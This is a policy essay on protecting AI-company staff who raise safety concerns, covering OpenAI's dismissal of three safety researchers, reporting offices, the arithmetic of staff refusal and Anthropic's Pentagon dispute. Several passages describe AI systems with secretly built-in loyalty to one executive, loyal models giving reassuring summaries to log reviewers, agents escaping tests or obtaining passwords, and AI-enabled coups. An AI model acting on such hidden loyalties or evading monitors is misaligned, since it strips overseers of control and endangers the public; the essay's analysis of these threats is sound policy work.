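OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a note of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the three had described in public. They added that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps personnel matters private. OpenAI also told NPR that the three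 had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They report hearing different reasons for their dismissals:

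- Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that he received nothing in writing.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He and Korbak both say that their managers also cited the disappearing messages.
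- Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access for her work, and says she asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported this immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

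On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying in it that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". That and OpenAI's account could both be true, because a company can approve a project with METR and still object to a particular message, or to staff using an app that keeps no record of what they send.

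OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, which rule they broke or what the investigators found. The researchers have published their letter but not their chats with Greenblatt, some of which were presumably deleted automatically. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of any leak to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The researchers have not settled on one explanation for their firing. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by Associated Press (2026) that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. He later wrote that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

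On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. They asked what information the researchers had shared, why sharing it justified dismissal and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. By the end of November there was no public sign of a reply or of a lawsuit by the three.

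One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Korbak said people still at OpenAI had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is second-hand, and frightened staff would be unlikely to confirm it in public.

### Why retaliation and discipline look alike

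Suppose a researcher tells an outside evaluator that a new model design hides most of the model's reasoning. This is a safety warning, because the design makes misbehaviour harder to catch. It also reveals something about the design that competitors would like to know. She and her manager could therefore honestly disagree about whether she raised a concern or leaked information.

Timing is often the best evidence of retaliation, but it is less useful in the OpenAI case. The researchers were campaigning against opaque designs, and the article that started the leak investigation was about such a design. The campaign and the investigation would have happened close together whether or not OpenAI wanted to punish anyone for campaigning.

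The researchers' reputation as critics also does not show whether the company was enforcing its secrecy rules fairly or getting rid of critics. Safety researchers have more reason than most staff to talk to outside safety groups, and many of them are outspoken, so a company that enforced its rules fairly could still dismiss mostly outspoken safety researchers. A company that wanted to remove its critics could use the same rules to do it.

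The employer's silence is equally ambiguous. OpenAI may be protecting the researchers' privacy or its own secrets, or it may have had no good reason to fire them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, suggests that the Aschenbrenner case may have influenced the company's silence, because Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI told him exactly why he was dismissed made it look worse. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend a vague explanation whether or not the company had a good reason.

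Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI's record justified assuming the worst until the company proved otherwise. The exit agreements are a fair reason for suspicion, because they show that OpenAI was once willing to use staff's own money to keep them quiet, but they are little evidence of what was on three phones in September 2026.

OpenAI could help separate the two explanations by showing that it had a written rule against using Signal with evaluators before the researchers used it. It could also show how it treated others who did the same. The Journal reported that security staff questioned other people too. If some of them had also used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, either the messages were a pretext or OpenAI found something worse about the three researchers. A court, or a regulator with the right powers, could require the company to hand over the investigation file. To benefit from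 whistleblower law, though, the researchers would first have to show that they had made a protected disclosure, and no American statute clearly protects a report to an outside evaluator.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. The policy lets staff report to managers, the legal and personnel departments or an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation, and states that staff may report to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

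The other companies' public promises at about that time were shorter. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of the code, but it is not specific to dangerous AI. xAI's 2025 framework mentions only briefly that staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In California, SB 53 now also requires an internal reporting channel.

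These promises barely cover talking to outside evaluators, which is why the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules. Anthropic has gone further by telling staff that they should share information with METR, except for certain categories. These include model architectures, so even Anthropic's more open rule would forbid the kind of disclosure that OpenAI suspected, though an engineer there would know this before speaking.

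A written policy also can't make managers act. According to the House Democrats, who cited The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to keep releases on schedule. An anonymous hotline would have helped these employees only if someone other than those executives received the reports.

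Surveys can show whether staff know about these channels and trust them. Boeing's survey of its certifying staff revealed more than its written policies did, but the public learned of it too late. A frontier developer could ask its staff whether they know how to report a danger and whether they would expect to be punished for reporting one, and let an outside body publish the results every year.

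### What a receiving office needs

An engineer who does not trust her employer's channels needs an office outside the company that can understand her report. If she sends it a security log of an AI agent obtaining a password it should not have had, someone there has to recognise what the log means. Such an office can easily be overwhelmed. The SEC's whistleblower office, which many people regard as a model, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two individuals. Critics cited by Beri and Baker put the staff who sift the tips at 30 to 50, which is roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. An AI office would probably hear from far fewer insiders, but each report might take a specialist days to check.

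A regulator also needs a way to receive reports that leaves no trace on the sender's devices. OpenAI's investigators asked to see messages on personal phones. California generally bars employers from demanding access to employees' private messages, but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct. If the engineer had written to a regulator on Signal, the investigators might have seen the chat. Reporting through an encrypted website on a borrowed computer would be safer, as would having a lawyer file the report without her name.

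The office must also be able to obtain evidence that the company does not want to hand over. An individual member of Congress can ask questions but cannot issue a subpoena. Representative Casar asked OpenAI for logs from its security incidents in August 2026. In a letter of 2 September, his office called the reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

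California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can issue subpoenas, but he says even those got him little from OpenAI. His lawsuit of 16 November accuses the company of endangering the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to give him details of all the incidents in which it had lost control of its agents, and that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

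If these claims are true, they show why an attorney general needs insiders. An investigator who does not know which records exist has to ask for broad categories, and the company can argue over what each category covers. An engineer who knows the date of an incident and the name of the log can tell the investigator what to demand.

Advice matters most before the engineer reports. She may not know whether she has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, or which recipients she can report to with legal protection. She may also be too stressed to work this out. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. They propose a body that could tell people in advance whether they have reasonable cause to report.

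The adviser should be separate from the investigator, because an official who hears about a serious danger may feel obliged to act on it before the employee has decided to report. The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority, a public body, has separate departments for confidential advice and investigations. In the United States, private lawyers and non-profits provide most of this advice. One non-profit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, lets AI staff put questions anonymously to independent experts without sharing confidential information.

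Of existing public offices, the EU's AI Office comes closest to meeting these needs. It employs technical specialists and has an encrypted reporting tool, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. But it cannot protect an engineer in California from dismissal. California's attorney general can sue her employer, but his office does not give legal advice to individuals, and SB 53 gives him no specialist AI staff. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has people who could read her log, but it cannot compel a company to hand one over.

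## Refusal by staff, and what automation does to it

An employee who has nowhere safe to report concerns can still refuse to do the work. One refusal rarely stops a company, but a chief executive who needs 20 people for an illegal or reckless plan has to persuade all 20, and any of them can delay it without help from a lawyer or regulator.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an act needs k people, and each independently refuses with probability 0.1. The act goes ahead only if everyone agrees, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power k. With 20 people that is 12 per cent, so the act will probably fail even though each person is very likely to agree. With two people it is 81 per cent.

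This assumes the leader cannot replace anyone. If he can quietly ask a second person whenever the first refuses, a post stays empty only when both refuse, with probability 0.01. The 20-person plan then goes ahead 82 per cent of the time. Refusal works much better when the people who refuse also tell someone. On average two of the first 20 people asked would refuse, and either could go to a regulator.

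The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues share managers, rumours and financial interests. Suppose that at half of all companies nobody would ever refuse, and at the other half each person refuses with probability 0.2. The average probability of refusal is still 0.1, but the 20-person plan now has a 51 per cent chance of going ahead with no refusals.

| People needed | Independent refusals | Leader can ask a second person for each post | Refusers only at half of companies |
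|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 51% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% | 82% |

In the extreme case, where staff either all agree or all refuse, the plan goes ahead 90 per cent of the time whether it needs two people or 2,000.

Nobody has measured how often staff at AI companies would refuse orders, and the rate surely depends on what they are told to do. A company can make rules that increase the number of staff who must cooperate for an order to be carried out. Dual authorisation, for example, requires two people to approve the copying of model weights.

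### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft then offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him. By Monday morning about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The total soon passed 700, and Transformer puts the final share at 95 per cent. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed even though he had voted as a director to remove Altman. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

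If 770 people each refused independently with probability 0.1, about 77 would refuse, and the number would almost never exceed 110. So 0.1 was far too low for this case. The count alone does not prove that staff influenced one another, because each might separately have wanted Altman back. But they shared strong reasons to refuse. Microsoft's offer removed much of the risk of leaving, and the crisis threatened a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Each new signature also made signing safer for the next person, since OpenAI could hardly dismiss 500 people.

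Military coups can work in a similar way. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, summarises a book on them by the political scientist Naunihal Singh in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a plotter's main task is to persuade them that everyone else has already joined. By that Monday afternoon, an OpenAI employee could easily guess which side would win.

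Transformer notes that four employees known for their work on safety or policy, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner, appear not to have signed, though one of them, Jan Leike, did call on the board to resign.

The threat succeeded, but it was used against the board that was meant to oversee the company. The directors had told staff very little, so most of the staff who overruled their decision did not know the reasons for it. Later reporting suggests the directors believed Altman had misled them. An investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and he rejoined the board. Transformer, citing The Washington Post, reports that employees had no way to give the investigators information in confidence.

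A private board is unusually vulnerable to the threat of mass resignation, because a company without staff is worth little and its directors would have nothing to oversee. A court or regulator can function without OpenAI's employees, so a mass resignation would embarrass it but not remove it.

### From Project Maven to "Pacing the Frontier"

Staff have more often used their numbers to oppose a particular project. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. They circulated an open letter, asked hostile questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, describes the campaign in Deccan Herald's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* and concludes that it worked.

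Refusal by staff worked on Google, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that 20 people using Maven can do targeting work that once took 2,000. Most of those 2,000 could not have stopped an operation alone, since the army could replace them, but far fewer people now see the work and have a chance to object to it.

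Google's staff had less success in 2026. In April more than 600 of them asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Google signed a deal anyway that allows "any lawful use", as did OpenAI, Microsoft and several others, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In May, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, partly over military work, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. (Compulsory recognition under British law covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still decline to discuss its military contracts.)

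Google may have resisted this time because so many rivals were willing to take the work. Staff are also more worried about their jobs. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, counts close to 400,000 layoffs in the technology industry since 2025. She also describes a petition at Meta, with over 1,600 signatures, against training AI models on data collected about how employees use their computers. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice want working groups of non-managers to have a real say in how the company uses AI, which would be more permanent than ending one project.

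The largest joint statement by frontier staff was a request to government and involved no refusal. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Because their bosses had also signed, ordinary employees risked little by signing, but they also put little pressure on those bosses. The letter matters more as a request to public authority from people who know the technology than as pressure on employers.

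Its signatories went to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by carrying on while the others wait. A strike at one developer would have the same weakness, because it could hand the lead to a rival.

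In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report based partly on interviews with a dozen employees, describes staff of several companies meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some urged their top executives to pause development, and others formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to press for stronger safeguards. Executives also worried that an agreement among rivals to slow down might break antitrust law.

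### Organising AI staff under US labour law

In November 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed that safety-minded staff form a union, or something close to one. It argued that a dozen leading researchers are so hard to replace that a company would negotiate with them even if the law didn't require it. Staff could demand that the company bring in outside evaluators by a fixed date, or disclose how much of its computing power goes to safety. Executives' promises could also be more believable if the organisation would protest publicly when one was broken.

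US law does offer such a group some protection. The National Labor Relations Act covers two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven non-union machinists in Baltimore who were fired after walking out of a bitterly cold workshop.

It matters whether a protest concerns working conditions. Meta's staff objected to surveillance of their own work, which is plainly a working condition, while Google's objected to what the Pentagon might do with AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests choosing issues that raise both kinds of concern, such as the staffing of safety teams or AI research that automates researchers' jobs. The blog adds that a general fear of catastrophe would probably not qualify, because a catastrophe would ruin everything, not working conditions in particular.

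Legal protection also depends on how staff refuse, which limits their ability to act as a check. The labour board and the courts generally protect people who walk out, but not people who stay at work and decline part of it. An evaluator who does every task except the one she thinks reckless may therefore have less protection than one who goes on strike. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who refuse to take part in a breach of the law, though it does not cover refusing an order that is reckless but lawful.

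The Act does not cover supervisors or independent contractors, so it does not protect a chief information security officer who refuses to approve a copy of the weights. Companies may also permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, although the strikers keep a claim to later vacancies. Andrias adds that employers can delay recognising a union for years and that the penalties for illegally dismissing organisers are extremely weak. Only 1.3 per cent of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union.

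Astral Codex Ten replies that scarcity protects researchers better than the law does. That is plausible for the few whom companies pay tens of millions of dollars, but an incident responder, a junior custodian or a security officer is easier to replace. In September about 14,000 security officers at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike over alleged unfair labour practices, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Unlike most of the researchers, they have a union, but they work for staffing agencies, and their dispute was not about AI safety.

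The blog suggests a deal between staff at different companies. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a dangerous design before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff would ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic built it. Both groups could then refuse to build it without giving a rival the lead.

Antitrust law is more lenient toward agreements between workers than agreements between companies. But the Supreme Court held in 1945 that a union loses its exemption when it joins with employers to restrain trade, so a deal that the two chief executives had quietly encouraged would be risky. Astral Codex Ten says its example may be borderline legal and expects any penalty to be weak. That seems too confident, since people who win antitrust suits can collect three times their losses. The deal also wouldn't bind Meta or a Chinese developer, as the blog acknowledges.

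Staff may also be able to use this leverage without organising. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism from staff because they fear losing talent. He cites Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law, which would have overridden most state rules on frontier models. After fierce criticism, much of it from outside the company, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Wiblin thinks the changes would still leave states unable to halt dangerous training.

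All these methods depend on companies needing their staff. Lovely points out that AI researchers are working to make themselves unnecessary, and Astral Codex Ten warns that this could begin within a year.

### AI systems that obey one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar follow this thought to its extreme in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize control of a country. The part of their argument that concerns staff has five steps:

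1. Leaders today need many people to carry out their plans, and some of those people may refuse.
2. AI systems will become able to do those people's work.
3. Developers can build AI systems that obey one person, openly or in secret.
4. Leaders will put such systems in the place of staff.
5. A leader who has done so can act without anyone who might refuse or report the plan.

Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, and soldiers' reluctance to attack their own country has stopped many plots. But OpenAI's staff supported their leader, so automating staff's work removes a check only where some of them would have refused.

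The prediction about AI's abilities explicitly concerns systems far beyond those of 2025. Forethought imagines AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as hacking and strategy, and estimates that a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. It does not claim to know when such systems will arrive.

Whether AI systems would obey one person is harder to judge. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect this by default, since there will be pressure to make AI obey both the law and the person in charge. But they worry that executives would gain from obedient systems and have the authority to ask for them. In one of their scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers say these would harm productivity. The system will then help with acts that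 are wrong but legal, including building a hidden loyalty to the chief executive into the next model.

That next model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to systems that armies buy. Forethought concedes that in 2025 this would have taken a lot of technical work and been easy to detect. OpenAI also could not keep its agents inside a test in July 2026, so a plotter could hardly have trusted them with a coup. Forethought answers that a coup using unreliable AI might still succeed for a while, until the AI turned on the person who had used it.

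Competition makes replacement likely, because a company that automates its research can move faster than one that does not. A leader also would not have to replace everyone. Davidson suggests on AXRP that a plotter could succeed if a tenth of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a crisis.

If 20 copies of one model replace 20 people, the copies count as roughly one person in the formula. They have the same training, so if one would obey an order, the others probably would too. The shared training could also help, because if the model reliably refused, every copy would refuse.

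### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation inside a frontier developer. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, it reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code accepted into the company's software in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic says people still supervise this work. It also says it used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate, and no outsider has confirmed them.

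Supervision counts against the strongest version of Forethought's argument. On these figures, people led about three-quarters of the research in August, and someone could have objected to the rest. A chief executive who wanted to build a hidden loyalty into the next Claude would still have had to deceive or recruit several of these people.

But the number of supervisors also matters. Suppose a project that once needed 20 engineers now needs four, each directing a group of AI agents. If each engineer independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses rises from 12 per cent to 66 per cent, even though a human still supervises every piece of work. The four may also understand less of what they approve, because they did not write it.

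The share of code that Claude writes cannot show whether automation has made refusal by staff less effective. A company may use AI to do more projects with the same number of staff, so that each project needs fewer people. A better measure would be how many people must agree before anyone can change a model's rules about whom it obeys, switch off monitoring or start a large training run. A regulator could ask each developer for those numbers every year.

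### Three remedies and their costs

Forethought's most direct proposal is to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. Every copy could then refuse an order that frightened employees might obey.

Deciding what counts as unlawful is difficult. In a constitutional crisis, two officials may each insist that the other is breaking the law, and the AI system may lack the facts to judge between them. Some dangerous acts, such as building a hidden loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal at all. A blanket ban on such acts would hamper honest researchers, who sometimes build models with hidden goals to practise detecting them. Whoever trains the system can also remove its refusals later. Forethought replies that this becomes harder when the rules are also in contracts with governments, which a company cannot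 change by itself.

Another proposal is to log what people ask internal AI systems to do, and have several people read the logs. The most sensitive requests would also need approval from more than one person. This restores some of the human attention that automation removes, and it can reveal a worrying pattern across conversations that each look harmless. The rule would have to cover the chief executive, who might otherwise demand unmonitored access by citing productivity or legal risk.

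Logs are only useful if somebody can read them. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's investigators relied on one of OpenAI's own models for much of the reading. If the system that reads the logs is loyal to the person under suspicion, it will give the human readers a reassuring summary. Using another developer's model would help, but the company would have to show a competitor some very sensitive records. Reading logs also takes up the time of people hired to build things, so managers under pressure will be tempted to cut back on it.

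Forethought also wants wider access to the most capable systems, so that no small group has them to itself. Employees, outside auditors and several branches of government could then check one another. An auditor with a much weaker model than the company's might never find a loyalty that the company's model had hidden.

Wider access makes leaks and misuse more likely, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. RAND's limit on weight custodians seems to conflict with wider access, but the two can be partly reconciled, because a person can use a model through a monitored connection without being able to copy it. Forethought would vary access by what a system can do. Employees and auditors would get the systems that do AI research, while new hacking abilities would go first to the people defending critical systems. Unless a law specifies who those people are, the company's executives will choose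 them.

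## Which public authority staff should answer to

A law could take that choice away from executives, along with the power to vet staff, receive their reports and punish them, but it would have to give those powers to somebody else. If they all go to one official instead of one chief executive, engineers may simply have a more powerful boss.

### National security agencies, the company or the law

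Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the best-known case for putting frontier staff under the national security agencies. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he predicted that the US government would run the most advanced AI work as a national security project. He argued that this was better than leaving it to start-ups, because only the government has the intelligence files, secure sites and counterintelligence officers to keep foreign spies out. He also wanted technology this powerful to have a proper chain of command.

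Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War), made the democratic argument for state control in February 2026. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes his post in full. For an engineer, the attraction of state control is protection, because the state, unlike her employer, can arrest someone who threatens her family.

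Anthropic has made the strongest recent case for leaving a company free to refuse the government, though it has not argued that its staff should answer only to the company. In a January 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. Governments command armies and police, so a model that obeys them completely could do more harm than one whose developer can refuse. The developer may also know better than a general what its model can't do reliably. On this view, staff loyal to the company help it resist an abusive government.

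Others want staff to owe their duty to the law and to have several places to report. Forethought, which warned of AI-enabled coups, wants several branches of government able to check one another. Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act want staff to be able to go to Congress as well as to regulators. Someone who wanted to misuse AI would then have to control all these bodies. But more people would learn secrets, decisions would take longer, and each body might assume another is dealing with the problem.

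### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

State control protects staff only if officials decide security clearances on security grounds. Chris Krebs ran the federal agency for civilian cyber defence during the 2020 election and refused to endorse President Trump's false claim that Joe Biden had stolen it. By April 2025 he was an executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company.

On 9 April Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance. The White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* lists among his offences that he "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". Although Trump made no allegation against the people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", he also ordered agencies to suspend their clearances while officials reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest.

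SentinelOne said that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances and that it would cooperate with the review (Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*). Krebs resigned a week after the order. He told colleagues that "this is my fight, not the company's" (The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying 'this is my fight'*). Other security companies mostly kept quiet (Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne*, 2025).

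A company that sues may do better. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down a similar order against the law firm Perkins Coie, including the suspension of its lawyers' clearances, and the government appealed. But a company that depends on federal contracts has good reason to cooperate, and its employees can't make it sue.

SentinelOne could keep operating because fewer than 10 clearances were at stake. If a frontier developer's weight custodians all needed clearances, a single presidential memorandum could remove every one of them from work, whatever their individual records, and the developer could not keep operating.

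### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had already passed the kind of vetting that supporters of state control recommend. After an 18-month investigation, the Defense Department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or shut the model down, so its staff would probably not have known if the department had broken the terms.

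In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

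Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a memorandum in which Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, called Anthropic a "hostile party". The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

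In the memorandum, Michael also held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The basis for this was a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Amodei had since told the department that the company had no objection. Staff who ask how the military is using their model can evidently give officials a reason to distrust their employer.

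By 27 February, more than 200 employees of Anthropic's rivals Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting it, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). By 10 March the letter had nearly 900 signatures (Fortune, 2026). It urged the companies' leaders to refuse to let the government use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Some employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's own Pentagon deal.

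OpenAI had wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models and advise the government on risks, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). These researchers could have seen what Anthropic's staff could not, but they would have depended on the Pentagon for their clearances.

### Two rulings on the same facts

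The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier be malicious? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
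| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. She agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers. But she found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model once the department had it, and the government no longer claimed it could.

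Two of the three judges in Washington thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they pointed to an agency where Claude had turned down researchers' requests, and to Anthropic's claim that an operation under consideration would break its terms. They feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during combat. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malice. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority distinguished Lin's ruling without rejecting it, so both rulings stand.

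Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

If the Washington ruling survives, it could affect companies well outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send its employees into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk. The ruling also makes training a model to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought proposes, commercially dangerous, because any such model will sometimes refuse a lawful order.

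The dispute weakens the case for state control, since vetting and a Top Secret clearance did not protect Anthropic once it disagreed with the department. It also shows a weakness in relying on companies. Anthropic had to go to court to defend its refusal, and Google, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the terms it had rejected. If Amodei had accepted them too, Lin's ruling would not have helped his engineers oppose him, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers.

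### What ties public servants to the law

Supporters of state control can reply that officials must also obey the law, even when a superior wants them to break it. Several safeguards are meant to ensure this, and each has its own conditions.

Federal civil servants and military officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and do not swear loyalty to the president. Enlisted soldiers also swear to obey the president's orders, but in accordance with military law. An oath can remind people where their duty lies, but other rules must define that duty and protect those who carry it out. A legislature could require private staff to take an oath too. California already requires lawyers in private practice to swear to support the federal and state constitutions, and can disbar them for misconduct. An employee who guards a model's weights would gain little from an oath without a licence or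 a protected job.

Soldiers can go to prison for obeying an order that any ordinary person would know to be unlawful. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, although he said he had followed orders. But military law presumes that orders are lawful, so a soldier who refuses one risks punishment if a court finds it lawful. The duty to refuse unlawful orders works best when the order is plainly criminal and an independent court will rule on it afterwards.

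Civil servants have a right to refuse orders to break a law, rule or regulation. Like section 1102.5 in California, this right does not cover orders that are dangerous but legal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites *Whirlpool v. Marshall*, a 1980 Supreme Court case that let workers refuse tasks they reasonably feared would kill or seriously injure them, but an engineer who fears for the public rather than herself could not rely on that ruling.

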